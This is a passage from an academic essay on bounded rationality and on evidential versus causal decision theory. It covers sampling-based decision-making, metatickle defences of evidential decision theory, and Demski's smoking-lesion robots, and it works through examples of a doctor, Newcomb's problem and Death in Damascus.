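### One sample or three

Suppose the clinic's drug has the side effects described earlier, which are as bad as a 15-percentage-point loss in the chance of recovery. Treatment is then right for a severely ill patient and wrong for a mildly ill one. The exact posterior probability of severe illness is 70%, so a doctor who calculates it will treat and be right 70% of the time.

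A doctor without time for this might recall one past patient with the same signs and treat if that patient turned out to be severely ill. This is sampling from the posterior, provided that severe cases come to mind with their posterior probability, here 0.7. She then treats 70% of the time and is right with probability 0.7 when she does. Otherwise she withholds treatment and is right with probability 0.3. Overall, she is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If she recalls three patients and goes with the majority, she treats 78.4% of the time and is right 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 61.4% of the time.

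| Samples | Majority favours the likelier option | Choice is right |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | – | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 63.5% |
| Exact calculation | – | 70% |

The first sample adds eight percentage points to the chance of a right choice, and the next two together add 3.4. If a right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, those two samples are worth 0.034, so they are worth taking only if each costs less than about 0.017. A second sample without a third is worth nothing, since it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. The stakes are smaller in the clinic, where the right choice raises the chance of recovery by only five percentage points, so each extra sample has to cost less than about 0.08 of a point.

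A single sample is a terrible estimate of the posterior, since it gives 0% or 100% when the truth is 70%, but choosing by it lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points. That is near the worst case. The loss peaks at 12.5 points when the true probability is 75% and falls to zero as the probability approaches 50% or 100%.

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) work out how many samples an agent should take to earn the most rewards per hour when the only drawback of sampling is the time it takes. With 100 seconds and a task that takes one second, an agent that guesses makes 100 choices and gets about 50 right. If it spends another second drawing a sample before each choice, it makes only 50 choices, so it does no better than guessing even if every one is right.

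Their reasoning also applies to the 70% case. Suppose acting takes ten seconds and drawing a sample takes one. Guessing then yields 3.0 right choices per minute, one sample per choice yields 3.2, and three samples yield 2.8. Three samples beat one only if acting takes more than about 34 times as long as drawing one sample. Vul and colleagues average over all probabilities, because the agent doesn't know in advance how hard a choice will be. They find that if a mistake loses as much as a success gains, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing one sample.

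These figures apply only if the agent can move straight on to another choice of the same kind. A surgeon with one patient can't make up for a mistake by operating faster. The samples must also come from the correct posterior. If the doctor mostly remembers patients from a hospital where severe cases were common, recalling more of them won't correct the bias.

### Evidence from people

Vul and colleagues describe an analysis by Noah Goodman and colleagues of how more than a hundred people classified new objects after learning to sort objects into two categories. The proportion of people who put each object in a category matched an exact Bayesian calculation almost perfectly. But judging by their answers across seven test objects, each person seemed to have adopted one rule or a few rather than averaging over every possible rule, and more people adopted the more probable rules. The group looked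 Bayesian because its members had, in effect, sampled different rules.

If sampling takes time or effort, people should sample more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this on 25 earlier studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would occur. For each study, they calculated how much money people could gain by always choosing the likelier outcome instead of matching their guesses to its frequency, and estimated how many samples people appeared to use. The two correlated at 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). This fits the prediction, but the studies differed in many other ways. The sample counts are also inferred from how consistently people chose, so people who were simply more attentive when more money was involved would produce much the same pattern.

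An agent that takes few samples may miss a rare disaster. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) illustrates this with Russian roulette, giving the thrill of surviving a utility of 1 and death a utility of minus one billion. Someone who imagines outcomes as often as they really occur will think of death in one sample out of six on average, and needs 51 samples to be 99.99% sure of declining. For a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance, they would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of thinking of it.

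They propose that people instead imagine each outcome with a frequency proportional to its probability multiplied by how extreme its utility is. In Russian roulette, death is then almost certain to come to mind first, so one sample is enough to decide. To correct for oversampling extreme outcomes, the agent gives them less weight when averaging several samples. This correction is incomplete, and with one sample there is nothing to average, so she overestimates the expected harm about sixfold but still makes the right choice. An unbiased method would give her the right estimate on average, but with few samples it would often lead her to play and risk death.

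This approximation distorts beliefs where doing so least harms the choice, so one can't judge it by its distance from the exact posterior. It also needs information that a limited agent may lack, because the ideal weights depend on the expected utility that the agent is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest substituting the average outcome of earlier, similar decisions. They suppose that memory supplies the rest of the weighting by storing extreme events more strongly.

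To test the idea, Lieder and colleagues recruited 100 people online and asked them how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015, with a bonus for accuracy. The participants also rated how extreme each event was. Two of the events were attention checks, and the researchers excluded 22 people who failed at least one. Across the other 37 events, people tended to overestimate the frequency of more extreme events more, with a rank correlation of 0.46, though the correlation across individual judgments was only 0.14. They put murder at 159 times its true frequency and suicide at about ten times, but underestimated headaches by 4%. Murder is also much rarer than headaches, so rarity might explain part of the pattern, although the researchers cite other experiments in which people overestimated extreme events regardless of their frequency.

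By contrast, *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people who learn about a gamble by playing it repeatedly choose as if they gave rare events too little weight. Sampling in proportion to probability could explain this, since someone who recalls five plays has a 59% chance of recalling none in which a 10%-probability event occurred. So people may sometimes sample this way and sometimes favour extremes, and a good theory would have to predict when they do each.

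A method that takes little computation can also cause problems that appear only later. Someone who stops looking as soon as the evidence seems strong enough will sometimes stop after one unusually strong piece. *Rational inference strategies and the genesis of polarization and extremism* reports a reanalysis of seven studies in which people gathered information piece by piece. The information they considered was more extreme than what their environment naturally provided. Stopping early may have been sensible for the choice at hand and still have left them with views that would mislead them in the next one. Lieder and Griffiths can allow for this, because they count a belief's value for future decisions as part of the result, but doing so makes the calculation much harder.

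### Whether costs can justify anything

The sampling example also shows why critics distrust this approach. If someone acts on one sample, a researcher can call that optimal by assuming that each sample costs between 0.017 and 0.08. If the person uses three samples, the researcher can call that optimal too by assuming a cost between 0.011 and 0.017.

In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that researchers choose different kinds of limit to explain memory, attention and language. They warn of "just-so" explanations and prefer a single limit on how much information a mental process can carry. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus doubt that any sensible trade-off between effort and accuracy explains why parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords or why people die taking selfies. Memory tricks also let ordinary people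 remember far more than usual, which suggests that some apparent limits come from poor methods.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers must either base the limits they assume on evidence or test them. They also think that a shortage of time and a small working memory are different limits, so combining them into one measure would be a mistake. Requiring evidence or tests is a good answer where researchers follow it. In the sampling example, one could measure how long a sample takes, pay people by the minute, and predict how their choices will change when the pay changes. Such predictions can fail. In simple visual tasks, people gather more evidence before answering than would maximise their rewards per second. A researcher could still call this behaviour optimal by assuming that people also dislike making mistakes, but would then need separate evidence of that dislike.

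The reply is weaker on how to tell a bad strategy from a real limit. Lieder and Griffiths admit that poor performance may come from either or both. They suggest assuming that people use the best strategy and inferring the limits from that. This may be a useful way to discover limits, but the data used to infer them can't also show that people use the best strategy.

Designers of artificial agents have less trouble here, because they can measure the machine's speed and look up the price of running it. They can decide whether to pay for a language model's reasoning step, which helped so much in the test with the fictional laboratory, in the same way as they would decide whether to draw two more samples, except that the price is known. They still have to specify the situations the agent will face and what counts as a good result, and a convenient choice of either could make almost any program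 look optimal.

It is also hard to separate an agent's beliefs from its decision rule. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz imagines a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. She then notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, and switches to the Xi'an noodles. On one account, her preferences are stable but she can only consult them imperfectly, and the comparison gives her a hint about how much she likes Xi'an noodles. On another, her preferences are just her dispositions to favour one dish or another when she consults herself, so they are much less orderly. Aronowitz shows that the two accounts can share the same mathematics, so observing the diner's choices cannot determine which account is correct.

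The doctor who acts on one remembered patient raises the same problem. She may believe that severe illness is 70% likely and consult that belief carelessly, or she may have no such belief, only a tendency to think of a severe patient seven times out of ten. Demski's argument that we shouldn't blame a rule for miscalibrated beliefs requires us to tell her beliefs apart from her decision rule. Bounded optimality doesn't require this distinction because it scores the whole program.

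### Learning which advice to trust

Bounded optimality requires the designer to know the class of environments and find the best of an enormous number of programs. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) instead ask how a limited agent should learn over an endless series of decisions. They start with a choice between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that the agent knows every mathematical truth, so it offers no guidance beyond working out the digit, which no real agent can do. If the digit is as unpredictable as a coin toss for an agent with limited computing power, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

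In their theory, the agent chooses an option each round, estimates the reward it will get (between 0 and 1) and then receives the actual reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
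- If a hypothesis goes on forever promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice in some rounds, and the total by which the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises grows without limit.

Suppose each round offers a choice between a new, distant digit of π and a sure payment that varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. That promise is always kept, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, they average 0.5 in the tests, so it can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. Its estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of 0.5 and the sure payment. Because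 the agent may not overestimate in the long run, it must also earn that much, which requires taking the digit when the payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent can exist by constructing one that holds an auction each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but it cannot bid more than it has earned so far plus a small allowance. The agent follows the winning hypothesis, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Running the auction takes slightly more computation than the hypotheses use, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this extra computation is unavoidable.

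The agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. When it tests a hypothesis that recommends one box and promises the million against a perfect predictor, it receives the promised amount. When it tests one that recommends both boxes and promises more than the million, it receives less than promised. Oesterheld and colleagues define no reward for options the agent didn't take, so the agent doesn't consider the extra $1,000 that, according to CDT, it would have gained by taking both boxes. EDT also recommends one box, but this agent chooses by testing promises and doesn't need explicit conditional probabilities.

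Testing could also help the doctor in the original clinic, provided she tries "treat everyone" and "treat no one" on patients chosen independently of the cue that sways her. If the cue decides which patients she tests each policy on, she could end up with the same misleading figures she started with.

Both conditions concern an unlimited future. Any finite run of bad choices is compatible with them, so an agent could take the digit over a sure 0.6 for its first million rounds and still qualify. Similarly, a doctor facing a single unfamiliar patient could treat or withhold treatment without violating either condition. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation, and say that no theory could tell an agent how best to use ten hours of computing on any problem it might meet. Their agent also considers only the reward in the current round, and it may have to test a hypothesis that promises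 a large reward even if the test could kill it, as in Russian roulette.

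## Checking whether self-knowledge can supply the missing input

The doctor has no test for severity, but the cue that sways her must affect her thinking before it affects what she does. If she could notice the cue before she acts, she might not need the test. Since the early 1980s, some defenders of EDT have argued that a rational agent can always notice such a cue, so that a correlation like the doctor's never misleads a rational agent.

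### From the tickle to the metatickle

The word "tickle" comes from a variant of Newcomb's problem. Huttegger describes an agent whose left little finger tickles if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she notices whether it tickles, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so she takes both boxes under EDT as well as under CDT.

Real problems rarely come with such a convenient finger. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent has something just as good, namely knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this a metatickle. Applied to the smoking lesion, his argument goes like this:

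1. The lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke.
2. A rational person smokes only if her beliefs and desires make smoking the best option, so the lesion can affect her decision only by affecting those beliefs and desires.
3. She knows what she believes and desires.
4. Among people with exactly her beliefs and desires, those with the lesion are no more likely to smoke than those without it.
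5. Her smoking therefore gives her no further evidence about the lesion or about cancer, and EDT agrees with CDT that she should smoke.

Khan (2023) writes the last steps in symbols in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let C be the lesion, A smoking, S cancer, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Step 4 is P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C). Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so P(C | T & A) = P(C | T & not-A). Because smoking is evidence of cancer only through the lesion, P(S | T & A) = P(S | T).

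Eells had to assume that the lesion doesn't also change which decision rule a person follows. If it did, two people with the same beliefs and desires might choose differently because one of them had the lesion, and each would need to know her own rule as well as her attitudes. He thought a rational agent would regard any such influence as negligible compared with that of her training and general make-up.

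Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, reached a similar conclusion without mentioning common causes. He held that an agent's choice rests on the beliefs and desires she has when she finishes deliberating, which may differ from those she started with. She should therefore choose the act she expects to rate highest once she has made up her mind. An agent who has decided on one box expects the million to be there, and can see that she would get $1,000 more by taking both.

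Huttegger finds both versions vague about how an agent gets this self-knowledge. The agent can't look up her final attitudes, because they depend on what she concludes while thinking about them.

### Deliberation that stalls

In Brian Skyrms's model of this process, the agent starts with some probability x that she will take both boxes. As she deliberates, x rises whenever taking both has the higher expected utility and falls whenever taking one does. Her probability of getting the million is d higher if she takes one box than if she takes both. Taking one box is therefore worth 1,000,000 × d − 1,000 dollars more in expectation, so x falls as long as d is above 0.001.

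Skyrms assumed that d shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice, reasoning that by then she knows her own attitudes. If d = 3.2x(1 − x), for example, the gap is 80 percentage points when she is undecided. From there, she moves towards taking one box until x is about 0.03%, where d has fallen to 0.001 and the two acts are equally good. She can't become any more certain, because the correlation would then weaken further and taking both boxes would look better. Skyrms wrote that such an agent is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". In this example, she ends up certain of taking both boxes only if she starts more than 99.97% sure of it.

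This is awkward for Eells and Jeffrey, because their agent is nearly certain to take one box, which CDT forbids. Eells replied by adding a feeling of urgency that pushes the agent out of indecision. Huttegger objects that whether someone rushes or procrastinates isn't part of her preferences about the outcomes, so Eells has proposed a new decision theory. He also doubts that urgency on its own would favour two boxes over one.

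Huttegger instead drops the assumption that the agent learns about herself only by becoming certain of what she will do. In his model, the two conditional probabilities move towards each other as she deliberates, however likely she is to choose either act. She may lean towards taking one box at first, but she keeps examining her attitudes when the two acts have equal expected utility. The gap between the probabilities then falls below 0.001, and she becomes certain that she will take both boxes. This happens for a wide range of assumptions about how fast each process runs, provided that her attitudes eventually capture everything that links her choice to the prediction.

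The proviso is hard to meet. Huttegger points out that the correlation only has to become weak enough for the agent to change its decision, not disappear. But with the usual prizes, self-examination still has to reduce a gap of 80 percentage points to less than a tenth of a point. If the transparent box held $100,000, a gap of just under ten points would be small enough. The doctor needs less self-knowledge than either agent. If self-examination moved her two estimates of severe illness, 80% and 20%, evenly towards 50%, she would treat once the gap between them, initially 60 points, fell below 33.

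Even complete self-knowledge doesn't make the two theories agree everywhere. Khan applies Huttegger's model to a problem called Death in Damascus. Death, who is good at predicting where people will go, tells Tereza in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and she dies if Death is in the city she chooses. Surviving adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1. Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and f the probability that he is there if she flees. Staying has an expected utility of 10s and fleeing has an expected utility of 9 − 10f, so she is indifferent when s + f = 0.9.

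In Newcomb's problem, the comparison depends on the difference between two conditional probabilities, and self-examination removes that difference, but here the comparison depends on their sum. If the two probabilities move towards each other at the same speed, which Khan considers plausible, the sum never changes, and Tereza's starting beliefs determine her final choice. With s = 1% and f = 99%, the sum is 1 and she becomes certain to stay. A causal agent who keeps revising her estimate of where Death is as her inclination changes settles on fleeing with a probability of about 47%. Khan finds that Huttegger's evidential agent can reach that answer only under assumptions that look chosen to produce it. *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) had already argued that even ideal followers of evidential and causal decision theory would choose differently in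 some Newcomb problems where neither act is better in every state.

### How accurate an inner sign has to be

In the clinic, treatment is better in both states, so Tereza's difficulty doesn't arise. The doctor needs an inner sign she can rely on, and how accurate it has to be depends on how it is connected to her choice.

Suppose the cue works by making her uneasy. She feels uneasy with 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of mildly ill ones, and she has always treated when uneasy and not otherwise, apart from rare accidents that have nothing to do with severity. Once she notices the unease, severe illness is 80% likely whether she treats or withholds. The patient then has a 58% chance of recovery with treatment and 40% without. If she isn't uneasy, severe illness is 20% likely whatever she does, and the chance of recovery is 82% with treatment and 70% without. Under EDT she now treats everyone.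 Her unease doesn't match the severity of the illness in one patient in five, but this does no harm because severity influences her choice only through the feeling.

Now suppose that she notices something else, perhaps a slight queasiness around the severely ill, and still can't detect the cue. The queasiness gives the right reading, "severe" or "mild", with probability r. Among patients of the same severity, it is independent of whether she treats. After a "severe" reading, Bayes's rule gives

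P(severe | treat) = 0.8r / (0.8r + 0.2(1 − r)) = 4r / (1 + 3r)

P(severe | withhold) = 0.2r / (0.2r + 0.8(1 − r)) = r / (4 − 3r)

If a patient is severely ill with probability p, the chance of recovery is 0.9 − 0.4p with treatment and 0.8 − 0.5p without. An EDT doctor puts a different p into each formula, so she treats when

0.9 − 0.4 × 4r / (1 + 3r) > 0.8 − 0.5 × r / (4 − 3r)

This simplifies to 27r² − 25r + 2 > 0. If the sign is better than chance, the condition holds when r is above (25 + √409)/54, about 0.837. After a "mild" reading, 1 − r replaces r, and she treats only if r is above about 0.912.

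| Accuracy of the sign | After "severe": treat / withhold | After "mild": treat / withhold | Whom she treats under EDT | Patients who recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 58.0% / 70.0% | 58.0% / 70.0% | Nobody | 55% |
| 80% | 52.4% / 55.0% | 70.0% / 77.1% | Nobody | 55% |
| 90% | 51.1% / 45.4% | 77.7% / 78.6% | Those with a "severe" reading | 64.5% |
| 95% | 50.5% / 38.7% | 83.0% / 79.4% | Everybody | 70% |

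The middle columns show the chances of recovery she expects based on her old habits, and the last column shows what happens if she acts on those expectations. With a sign that is right 80% of the time, she loses 15 recoveries per hundred patients, the same as with no sign. When the sign's accuracy is between 83.7% and 91.2%, she treats only after a "severe" reading and loses between five and six. Above 91.2%, she loses none. A CDT doctor who knows what the treatment does loses none at any accuracy.

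The thresholds also depend on how strongly the cue sways her. If she had treated 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, the sign would have to be right more than 96.3% of the time for her to treat everyone. If she had treated 60% and 40%, she would treat everyone without any sign.

A feeling that is 80% accurate is therefore enough if severity affects her decisions only through that feeling. It is useless if it merely accompanies severity. She can find out which is the case if she later learns how severe each patient's condition was. She would note her feeling about each patient and then check whether, among patients who gave her the same feeling, she had treated the severe ones more often. If she had, something besides the feeling was influencing her.

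### Slips and better-informed predictors

An agent might know her attitudes perfectly and still fail to do what she decides. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses Bas van Fraassen's example of this, a prisoner's dilemma between near-twins, each of whom thinks the other tends to make the same slips she does in carrying out a decision.

Two players can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves theirs. Suppose both have decided to take the money, but once in a million times they slip and leave it, always together. If one player finds herself leaving the money, she must have slipped, so the other has slipped too and she gets the million. If she takes it, the other has taken it as well and she gets only $1,000. EDT therefore favours leaving the money, however rare the slips are. Knowing her own beliefs and desires doesn't help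 her, because they don't cause the slips.

Armendt concludes that Eells needs a further premise, which Armendt calls symmetric fallibility. Whatever the other player does, the agent must think she is as likely to decide to take and end up leaving as to decide to leave and end up taking. Eells and Elliott Sober defended a similar premise. They argued that if an agent's act will match the other player's whatever she decides, there is little point in applying a theory of rational choice to her, and that EDT does badly only to the extent that her act will match regardless of her decision. Armendt replies that the players' failures to carry out their decisions can be correlated without making anyone's act inevitable, and that EDT then fails in problems where there is still a point in applying a theory of rational choice. The money example supports him, since the players carry out their decisions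 999,999 times in a million.

A better answer for an evidentialist is to apply EDT to decisions instead of completed acts. The other player slips with the same tiny probability whatever this player decides, so deciding to take the money has an expected value almost $1,000 higher. This answer would also work in the doctor's case if the cue only made her hand slip after she had decided, but it doesn't help if the cue influences the decision itself.

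A predictor can cause the same trouble by knowing more about the agent than she knows about herself. Someone with a scan of her brain might predict her choice from processes she can't discover by introspection. Huttegger accepts that an agent who believes this may end up taking one box under EDT. He adds that a causal agent in her position has a problem too. She takes both boxes, but she must believe that something other than her reasons is moving her, so she may be choosing correctly "for the wrong reasons".

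The philosopher Frank Ramsey held that a present choice is never evidence about the past for the person making it. If that were right, EDT would agree with CDT about both the brain scan and the clinic. But the doctor has records of which patients she treated and how ill they were, and on Ramsey's view she would have to ignore those records while she decides. Huttegger avoids this problem by limiting his claim to agents who act with integrity in his sense.

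Arif Ahmed, who defended EDT in a 2014 book, thinks that realistic medical examples work as Eells said. Smoking probably encourages more smoking by acting on the brain's reward pathway, and therefore on desire. If the smoker knows how much she wants a cigarette, EDT and CDT agree. But if a correlation remains even when the agent has complete self-knowledge, Ahmed thinks she should act on it. If two players resemble each other in how they reason as well as in what they want, he would have each leave the $1,000 when the other's choice is more than about 50.05% likely to match. In the bet on the past from *Causal Decision Theory is false*, no feeling could screen off Suzie's choice, so he would have her act on the correlation too.

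The doctor fits neither reply well. Her correlation persists given everything she knows about herself, yet acting on it harms her patients. Ahmed could answer that the cue couldn't affect the choice of a doctor who really used EDT, since only her beliefs and desires would count. This would be true of a doctor who wrote down every probability and followed the result. It is less convincing for Lewis's partly rational agent, or for anyone who is unsure of her own utilities. Huttegger defends introspection with Robert Stalnaker's point that people may have unconscious beliefs about their unconscious beliefs, and so know themselves better than they can say. But that helps only if the cue affects the doctor's choice through her beliefs, because her beliefs about her beliefs won't include any other influence. Experiments are needed to find out how well people or language models detect such influences.

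### A system best left alone

All these defences have the agent learn about whatever links her act to the state of the world and then condition on it. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that some causal reasoning can't be reproduced this way, even where nothing hidden influences the choice. His example is a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes. Its owner knows nothing about repairs. She should leave it alone, and Vassend thinks she can see this from two claims, without any precise probabilities:

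- Leaving the computer alone won't change the probability that it works.
- Any attempt to fix it will lower that probability.

He argues that an EDT agent can't accept both. Her overall probability that the computer works is an average of the probability if she leaves it alone and the probability if she tinkers, weighted by how likely she is to do each. Suppose it works two weeks in three when left alone and one week in three after tinkering. If she is 10% likely to tinker, the overall probability is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 63%. Leaving the computer alone therefore raises the probability to about 67%, contrary to the first claim. Conditioning on further facts doesn't help, because the same averaging applies whatever she conditions on.

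Under CDT she can accept both claims. Vassend illustrates this with a machine that works when two parts are in matching positions. If the first part is equally likely to be in either position and the second follows it 90% of the time, the machine works 90% of the time when left alone. When the owner forces the second part into a fixed position, it no longer follows the first, and the machine works only half the time. CDT represents forcing a part as changing the machine's causal structure, and doing nothing as leaving that structure unchanged.

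The proof has a gap. It multiplies each act's shortfall by the probability of that act, so there is a contradiction only if the owner assigns some probability to tinkering. If she is certain that she will leave the computer alone, both claims are true. In Huttegger's model of Newcomb's problem, deliberation ends in that kind of certainty. Vassend could reply that the owner needs the two claims while she is still deciding.

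Evidentialists have also objected that EDT gives the right advice here. If an owner expects a 67% chance of a working computer when she leaves it alone and a 33% chance when she tinkers, she will leave it alone under both EDT and CDT. Vassend answers that she can justify those figures only by comparing an undisturbed system with a disturbed one, which is causal reasoning. He sees no real difference between EDT and CDT if EDT may use conditional probabilities regardless of how an agent arrives at them.

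Another objection is that the owner should give up the first claim and say that the computer is more likely to work if left alone than she had expected overall. Vassend thinks this has a drawback, because the owner can then no longer base her overall expectation on how often the computer has worked in the past. The drawback seems small. If nobody tinkered in the past, the record shows how often the computer works when left alone, and she can use it to set that conditional probability.

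The example is therefore a weak reason to expect EDT to choose worse, but it does show that self-knowledge can't supply missing evidence about what an action leads to. An owner who has never opened the case has no record of what happens when she does, and knowing exactly why she is tempted to open it wouldn't tell her.

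## Comparing the evidential and causal rules when an input stays hidden

When the doctor can neither observe severity nor notice the cue that sways her, 70% of her patients recover under CDT and 55% under EDT. Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) examines a general explanation for results like this. EDT and CDT would agree for an ideal agent that could condition on every input to its decision. Real agents can't do this, so under EDT they treat some misleading correlations as reasons to act. CDT corrects the error by cutting the links that the missing inputs would have screened off.

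Demski found this plausible but noted that, if one-boxing is right in Newcomb's problem, CDT may be "at best a hack" that improves decisions in some cases and worsens them in others. He therefore looked for a problem in which the correction clearly helps. The classic smoking lesion was unsuitable because it is miscalibrated for agents who follow EDT.

### Robots that don't know their own tastes

In Demski's replacement, a factory has made two types of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether or not they smoke, and leaves the others alone. The robots know all this but can't see the list.

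| | Smokes, destroyed | Smokes, survives | Abstains, destroyed | Abstains, survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | −90 | 10 | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that chooses its acts. The choosing module uses the robot's utility function, but the belief module can't access that function or the calculation. A robot can therefore learn its type only from what it does, which rules out the tickle defence.

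Under CDT, a smoke-lover puts the chance of destruction at 50% whether or not it smokes. Smoking has an expected utility of −40 and abstaining −50, so it smokes. The hunter then destroys it, and it ends up with −90.

An evidential smoke-lover has a harder calculation, because how strongly smoking indicates a robot's type depends on how often each type smokes. Demski assumes that every robot occasionally smokes at random, with a tiny probability ε, so that the conditional probabilities are always defined. The other robots have no reason to smoke more than this. If smoke-lovers also smoked only at this rate, smoking would be no evidence of a robot's type, and a smoke-lover would smoke for the extra 10. But if smoke-lovers always smoked, smoking would almost prove that a robot was a smoke-lover. A smoke-lover would then expect −90 from smoking and about 0 from abstaining, so it would abstain.

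The population settles where the two acts are equally good for a smoke-lover. Suppose smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as the exploration rate ε. A robot that smokes is then a smoke-lover with probability k/(k + 1), while for one that abstains the probability stays very close to 1/2. The two acts are equally good when

10 − 100 × k/(k + 1) = −50

which gives k = 1.5. At that rate, smoking raises a robot's probability of being a smoke-lover from 50% to 60%, and the extra ten points of expected danger cancel the pleasure. If ε is one in a thousand, smoke-lovers smoke three times in two thousand. They end up with almost exactly −100, so EDT costs them 10 compared with CDT.

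One reader of the post worked out the result for any share n of smoke-lovers and checked it with a simulation. When n is below 90%, k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²), so smoke-lovers almost never smoke when ε is tiny. When n is above 90%, they smoke with probability p = 10 − 9/n, because even proof of being a smoke-lover adds less than ten points to the danger. At n = 95%, they smoke about 53% of the time and lose 4.7 on average compared with CDT.

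Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help, because a robot's belief module has no more information about its utility function on the day it is built than it does later. Another reader suggested that the robots might rewrite themselves to follow CDT with access to their real utility functions. Demski replied that robots that dislike smoking would see this as risky, since their real utility function might make them smoke. They could write a dislike of smoking into the new program, but that choice would also be evidence about their type, which would probably remove any reason to switch.

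Demski admits that these robots are badly designed, but in 2017 he thought the design was still a realistic extrapolation of existing AI systems and a fair model of how people can be ignorant of their own values. It isn't easy to produce the same failure with a better design. A third reader tried with an agent that is considering a mission, which gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 1,000 if it fails. The chance of success looks like 50%, but running a calculation would lose 10 and move the chance to 1% or 99%. Calculating first has an expected value of 34.5, and trying the mission without calculating has an expected value of −450. The reader argued that an EDT agent would sometimes skip the calculation and try anyway, because if it always calculated first, trying would be a sign that the answer was 99%. Demski answered that an EDT agent also conditions on the fact that it hasn't run the calculation.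 The reader then agreed that the example depended on confusing acting with computing. An agent that hasn't run a calculation is uncertain about the answer, so the answer can't influence what it does.

### A case in which CDT discards useful evidence

Johannes Treutlein replied to Demski with the same robots but different payoffs. The robots no longer care whether they survive. A smoke-lover gains 10 from the pleasure of smoking but later loses 100 to illness, unless the hunter destroys it first. Smoking is worth −100 to the other robots in any case, and abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

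Every smoke-lover should smoke, because the hunter will destroy it and smoking is then worth 10. A smoke-lover using CDT puts its chance of being destroyed at 50%, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains, so it gets 0. One using EDT reasons that a robot of the other type would never choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover and the hunter will destroy it. It therefore smokes and gets 10. With these payoffs, a smoke-lover loses 10 by using CDT, the same amount it lost by using EDT with Demski's payoffs.

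EDT's advantage isn't guaranteed if the robots sometimes smoke at random. A smoke-lover's expected utility from smoking is 100q − 90, where q is the probability that a robot that smokes is a smoke-lover. This is positive only if q is above 90%, which requires smoke-lovers to smoke more than nine times as often as the others. If they already do, evidential smoke-lovers keep smoking and EDT beats CDT. If both types smoke only by accident, q is 50% and smoking is worth −40, so evidential smoke-lovers keep abstaining and EDT has no advantage.

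Treutlein also doubted that the missing input explained EDT's error on Demski's payoffs. An evidential smoke-lover allows for the possibility that it is the other type of robot, yet values that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. Treutlein pointed out that an agent unsure of its utility function would ordinarily pair each type's probability with the same type's utilities:

E[U | a] = P(lover | a) × E[U_lover | lover, a] + P(other | a) × E[U_other | other, a]

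Both types then do the same calculation and choose the same act, so the act reveals nothing about a robot's type. On Demski's payoffs, smoking comes to 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining to −50, so every robot smokes. Smoke-lovers get the −90 they would get under CDT, and the others lose 1. On Treutlein's own payoffs, smoking comes to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so every robot abstains and the smoke-lovers again miss their 10. The consistent formula corrects EDT's mistake but also removes the information that made EDT useful. It also requires a common scale for the utilities of robots with different tastes.

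Another reader thought CDT was right on Treutlein's payoffs and retold the problem to show it. In a kingdom of good and evil people, nobody knows for certain which they are. A magic sword leads a good person to heroic deeds, which good people value at 10 and evil people at 0. It gives an evil person a lifelong itch, which everyone counts as a loss of 100. If most people are evil, it seems foolish for anyone to pick up the sword. Someone might feel a warm glow at the thought of heroic deeds and infer that they are good, but the reader thought this relied on information that the problem doesn't include.

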